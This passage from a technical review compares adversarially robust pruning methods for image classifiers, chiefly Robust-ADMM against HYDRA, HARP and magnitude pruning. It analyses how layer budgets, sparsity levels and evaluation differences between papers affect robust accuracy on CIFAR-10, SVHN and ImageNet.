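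Robust-ADMM's results do not seem to depend on gradient masking. At 99% sparsity, its networks' accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD, by 4.7 points on ResNet-18 and 5.3 on VGG-16. The dense networks had almost the same drops, 4.8 and 5.5 points.

Starting from a more robust dense network did not help either. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a dense ResNet-18 with TRADES, and it reached 49.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, over four points more than with standard adversarial training. After Robust-ADMM removed 99% of the weights, the TRADES network had 36.69% accuracy, about a point less than the one trained with standard adversarial training. VGG-16 showed the same pattern. At this sparsity, the limit on Robust-ADMM's performance therefore arises during or after pruning.

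### Separating the solver from the layer budgets

Pruning every layer to the same sparsity could by itself explain the collapse at 99.9%. The first layer of VGG-16 then keeps only one or two of its 1,728 weights, so whichever weights are kept, at most two of its 64 filters can respond to the input.

Zhao and Wressnegger observed this failure in BCS-P, a pruning method that does not use ADMM. BCS-P ended up with nearly uniform layer budgets and left only two weights in the first layer of VGG-16, and the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%. When they started BCS-P from better layer budgets, accuracy recovered to 30.34% under ten-step PGD.

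They took these budgets from LAMP, a rule for ordinary pruning, and also tried another rule, ERK. Both let small layers keep a larger share of their weights.

ERK, which Evci and colleagues used in 2020, allocates weights using only each layer's shape. The number of weights a layer keeps is proportional to the sum of its dimensions, while its total number of weights is their product. The first layer of VGG-16 has 3 input channels, 64 filters and a 3 × 3 window, so its dimensions sum to 73. For a layer with 512 input channels, 512 filters and the same window, the sum is 1,030. The larger layer therefore keeps 14 times as many weights as the first, although it has 1,365 times as many in total.

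LAMP, which Jaeho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021, also looks at the trained weights. It gives each weight this score:

score of w = w² / (w² + the sum of the squares of all larger weights in the same layer)

LAMP then keeps the weights with the highest scores across the whole network. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 1, 4/13 and 1/14. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP never empties a layer. In a layer where all weights are about the same size, the hundredth-largest weight scores about 1/100 whatever the layer's size, so two such layers would keep roughly equal numbers of weights even if one layer had a thousand times as many to begin with.

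ADMM can use such budgets without redesign, and Zhao and Wressnegger ran Robust-ADMM with both sets on CIFAR-10. They attacked these networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255 but did not use AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies below are probably about five points too high.

| Network and sparsity | Robust-ADMM, uniform, clean / robust (%) | Robust-ADMM with ERK (%) | Robust-ADMM with LAMP (%) | HYDRA with LAMP (%) | HARP (%) |
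|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 71.42 / 42.31 | 80.36 / 48.38 | 80.64 / 48.28 | 80.16 / 50.07 | 80.25 / 50.36 |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 26.39 / 20.62 | 54.51 / 33.06 | 57.16 / 34.05 | 57.07 / 35.91 | 63.99 / 39.39 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 62.28 / 37.54 | 70.33 / 43.30 | 74.38 / 46.39 | 76.75 / 47.96 | 78.58 / 48.71 |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 21.28 / 17.46 | 43.35 / 29.11 | 48.96 / 32.39 | 57.93 / 36.01 | 59.13 / 37.36 |

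Switching only the budgets to LAMP's raised Robust-ADMM's robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points at 99% sparsity and by 13 to 15 points at 99.9%. This closed about three-quarters of the gap to HARP in all four cases, leaving 2.1 and 2.3 points at 99% and 5.3 and 5.0 points at 99.9%. Budgets may still account for some of the remaining gap, since HARP tunes its own during training.

Comparing Robust-ADMM with HYDRA measures the solver's weakness more cleanly, because both can use exactly the same budgets. With uniform budgets, HYDRA led Robust-ADMM by an average of 4.1 points over the four cases. With LAMP budgets, the average lead shrank to 2.2 points, so about half of HYDRA's apparent advantage in choosing weights also depended on the budgets. A plausible reason is that mistakes matter more in a layer that keeps very few weights. If a layer keeps only 17, losing a few good ones can do serious harm.

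ADMM itself therefore accounts for only a modest part of Robust-ADMM's poor results on CIFAR-10. Its solver loses around two points compared with learned scores, and uniform budgets lose at least three times as many at 99% sparsity.

On ImageNet, however, Zhao and Wressnegger tried ERK and LAMP only with HYDRA, and both made it worse. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 fell from 19.76% with uniform budgets to 17.42% with ERK and 16.95% with LAMP. HARP's learned budgets, which put more weights into the early layers and the final one, reached 22.57%. A fixed rule that works on small images may therefore fail on large ones.

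With uniform budgets on ImageNet, Robust-ADMM also trailed HYDRA by 8.9 points at 90% sparsity, a much wider gap than on CIFAR-10. The training schedule may be one cause, since Zhao and Wressnegger shortened pruning on ImageNet to 5 epochs and fine-tuning to 25. If Robust-ADMM had the same limit, its dual variable had little time to build up and change which weights the projection keeps. It is also unknown whether they adjusted ρ for the larger network. The ImageNet figures are therefore weaker evidence against ADMM than the CIFAR-10 figures.

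### AutoAttack results in the Cagliari benchmark

Piras and colleagues, at the University of Cagliari, retrained Robust-ADMM with its released code for their benchmark. They attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Dense | Unstructured, 90% | Unstructured, 95% | Unstructured, 99% | Filters, 50% | Filters, 75% | Filters, 90% |
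|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 | 79.27 / 42.68 | 78.81 / 40.79 | 70.53 / 37.30 |
| VGG-16 | 74.65 / 41.59 | 74.76 / 39.92 | 72.67 / 38.44 | 57.69 / 31.30 | 74.58 / 39.67 | 70.51 / 37.74 | 58.58 / 31.79 |

Unstructured pruning with Robust-ADMM to 95% sparsity lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and 3.2 points on VGG-16. At 99% sparsity, the losses were 7.2 and 10.3 points. Most of the loss at 99% therefore occurs between 95% and 99%, where the number of remaining weights falls by a factor of five.

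Piras and colleagues also compare these results with the older PGD figures. For unstructured pruning, they quote original robust accuracies of 47% for ResNet-18 and 45% for VGG-16 at 93.75% sparsity, compared with 43.68% and 39.92% in their own AutoAttack tests at 90%. The original figures are 3.3 and 5.1 points higher, even though those networks kept fewer weights. Interpolating between the AutoAttack results at 90% and 95% gives about 42.8% and 38.8% at 93.75%, so the gaps at equal sparsity would be wider, at roughly 4.2 and 6.2 points. Retraining may account for some of this difference.

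The comparison for filter pruning is less reliable. Piras and colleagues quote the original results for ResNet-18 as 45%, 44% and 39%, but Ye and colleagues' main table gives 48.00%, 47.19% and 37.99% for pruning to a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the width.

Removing 90% of the filters gave almost the same accuracy as removing 99% of the individual weights, on both networks. If the 90% refers to filters, as the benchmark's definition of sparsity suggests, the two pruned versions of each network also have similar numbers of weights, because removing a filter also removes an input to the next layer. Unstructured pruning should normally do better at equal size, but pruning every layer by the same percentage may cancel that advantage. In the first layer, unstructured pruning at 99% leaves 17 weights, while filter pruning at 90% leaves six filters with 162 weights.

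Robust-ADMM compares well with other methods when it removes whole structures. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned channels on CIFAR-10 and found that Robust-ADMM performed about as well as HARP up to a fourfold reduction in computation, but worse at 10-fold and 20-fold reductions. HYDRA already lost a lot of accuracy at a twofold reduction. Sehwag and colleagues, who developed HYDRA, had seen the same weakness when removing half the filters from VGG-16 cut its robust accuracy under PGD from about 51% to 38.0%.

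The benchmark results on SVHN are erratic. Piras and colleagues had to adapt the Robust-ADMM code to that dataset and report no usable ResNet-18 networks. Their VGG-16 networks had clean accuracy of 62.25% at 90% sparsity, 52.24% at 95% and 64.91% at 99%. Clean accuracy should not rise when a network loses four-fifths of its remaining weights, so at least one of these networks probably trained badly. At 99% sparsity, their network had 37.91% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Zhao and Wressnegger obtained 27.39% with much higher clean accuracy. The two groups also calculated accuracy differently, so these results don't establish how well Robust-ADMM works on SVHN.

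### Against prune-then-fine-tune

None of these groups ran a fully controlled test of Robust-ADMM against prune-then-fine-tune, but their results allow three partial comparisons.

Sehwag and colleagues report 34.1% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity for both Robust-ADMM and magnitude pruning with adversarial fine-tuning, using the same architecture, dataset and attack. However, the methods started from different dense VGG-16 networks, so the equal scores do not show that they perform equally well. The dense network used for magnitude pruning had 51.9% robust accuracy and was trained with 500,000 additional images with automatically generated labels, while the one used for Robust-ADMM had 44.2%. Magnitude pruning therefore lost 17.8 points and Robust-ADMM 10.1, but these losses cannot rank the methods either, since more robust networks tend to have more to lose.

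HYDRA appears in both of their comparisons. At 99% sparsity, it led magnitude pruning by 7.6 points in one and Robust-ADMM by 3.8 in the other. These leads would place Robust-ADMM halfway between HYDRA and magnitude pruning only if HYDRA's lead over each method were the same under both training recipes. HYDRA kept 80% of the dense network's robust accuracy with the extra images and 86% without them, so the recipe affects how much robust accuracy pruning removes.

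The Cagliari benchmark comes closer to a direct test. Piras and colleagues measured plain magnitude pruning with the same attack and sparsities, once with uniform budgets and once with LAMP. The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and sparsity | Magnitude, uniform (%) | Magnitude with LAMP (%) | Robust-ADMM, uniform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 43.68 |
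| ResNet-18, 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 42.56 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 37.21 |
| VGG-16, 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 39.92 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 38.44 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 31.30 |

When both methods use uniform budgets, Robust-ADMM leads magnitude pruning by 3.8 to 7.2 points, much more than the average of 0.7 points that Ye and colleagues found for filter pruning. Using LAMP with magnitude pruning removes most of this lead. Magnitude pruning then trails Robust-ADMM by up to 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and beats it at two of the three sparsities on VGG-16. LAMP takes almost no extra computation, while ADMM takes an additional round of adversarial training.

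The magnitude baseline may be weaker than it should be. Piras and colleagues do not say which dense networks they pruned for it or how long they fine-tuned, and the dense networks for other methods in the benchmark differ by several points. An earlier test by Wang and colleagues also suggests that simple pruning can do better. Their ResNet-18 lost 2.6 points under PGD when they removed 90% of the weights in every layer.

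An ablation of HARP shows what happens when both methods have flexible budgets. Zhao and Wressnegger let HARP learn the budgets but left the scores at their starting values, so that within each layer it always kept the largest weights. The result is close to prune-then-fine-tune with well-chosen budgets. Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, it compares with Robust-ADMM as follows:

| Network and sparsity | Magnitude with learned budgets, clean / robust (%) | Robust-ADMM with LAMP, clean / robust (%) | Robust-ADMM's lead in robust accuracy (points) |
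|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 99% | 76.39 / 46.64 | 80.64 / 48.28 | +1.6 |
| VGG-16, 99% | 76.17 / 46.74 | 74.38 / 46.39 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 41.66 / 27.54 | 57.16 / 34.05 | +6.5 |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 36.76 / 28.02 | 48.96 / 32.39 | +4.4 |

ADMM makes little difference here at 99% sparsity, but its lead is substantial at 99.9%, where each remaining weight matters more and choosing weights by their magnitude in the dense network is more likely to keep the wrong ones. However, Robust-ADMM trained for 80 more epochs, which may account for some of that lead.

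### Newer work and variation between papers

Recent research on robust pruning has mostly moved on from ADMM. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve HARP and HYDRA, and its main experiments include no ADMM method. S2AP resembles SAFE, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights, but it applies the changes to the importance scores instead. It shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the robust loss most, then updates them to lower the loss at that shifted point. Small changes in the scores should then be less likely to change which weights are kept.

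On CIFAR-10, S2AP raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 in 23 of 24 comparisons, by at most 1.3 points. The best 99%-sparse ResNet-18 in the study reached 42.98% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 42.24% for HARP without S2AP. The study also measured how much the set of kept weights changed from the initial set during pruning. The same measurement on Robust-ADMM would show how often ADMM changes the selection that magnitude pruning would have made.

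The 2025 S2AP study also provides a check on HYDRA, because it repeats an earlier experiment. Zhao and Wressnegger had used HYDRA to prune a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 to 99% sparsity, and measured 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The S2AP study obtained only 36.10% with the same kind of network, loss, sparsity and attack, even though Zhao worked on both studies. That is slightly below the 36.69% that Zhao and Wressnegger had reported for Robust-ADMM.

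Results can therefore differ by up to six points between papers that seem to run the same test, so comparing HYDRA's result from one paper with Robust-ADMM's from another could put either method ahead. HYDRA's lead is credible because it appears when both methods are compared within the same paper. Sehwag and colleagues measured a lead of 3.8 points on VGG-16, and Zhao and Wressnegger measured leads of 3.3 to 7.0 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 across two networks and three forms of adversarial training.

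Robust-ADMM's results have been more consistent in recent tests. At 99% sparsity, Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy of 37.64% on ResNet-18 and 32.21% on VGG-16, and the Cagliari benchmark lists 37.21% and 31.30%. The ResNet-18 result from Sehwag and colleagues is the outlier. Their network reached only 36.1% against a weaker attack, and its clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with about 71% in both later tests. The 5.5-point lead they found for HYDRA on ResNet-18 probably reflects an unusually poor Robust-ADMM run.

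### Distance from the best dense networks

All of these networks are much less robust than the best dense ones. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported about 74% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a far larger network and many generated training images. The 99%-sparse ResNet-18 in the Cagliari benchmark reached half that. Pruning explains only about 7 of the 37 points between them, since the dense ResNet-18 reached 44.42%. The other 30 come from differences in network size, training data and training method.

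It is unclear how much of that extra robustness would remain after ADMM pruning. Larger networks seem easier to prune. When Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA to remove 90% of the weights of WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet, its accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 fell by only 0.3 points. But Robust-ADMM could still lose the extra robustness, as it lost the whole advantage of a better dense network in the TRADES results at 99% sparsity.
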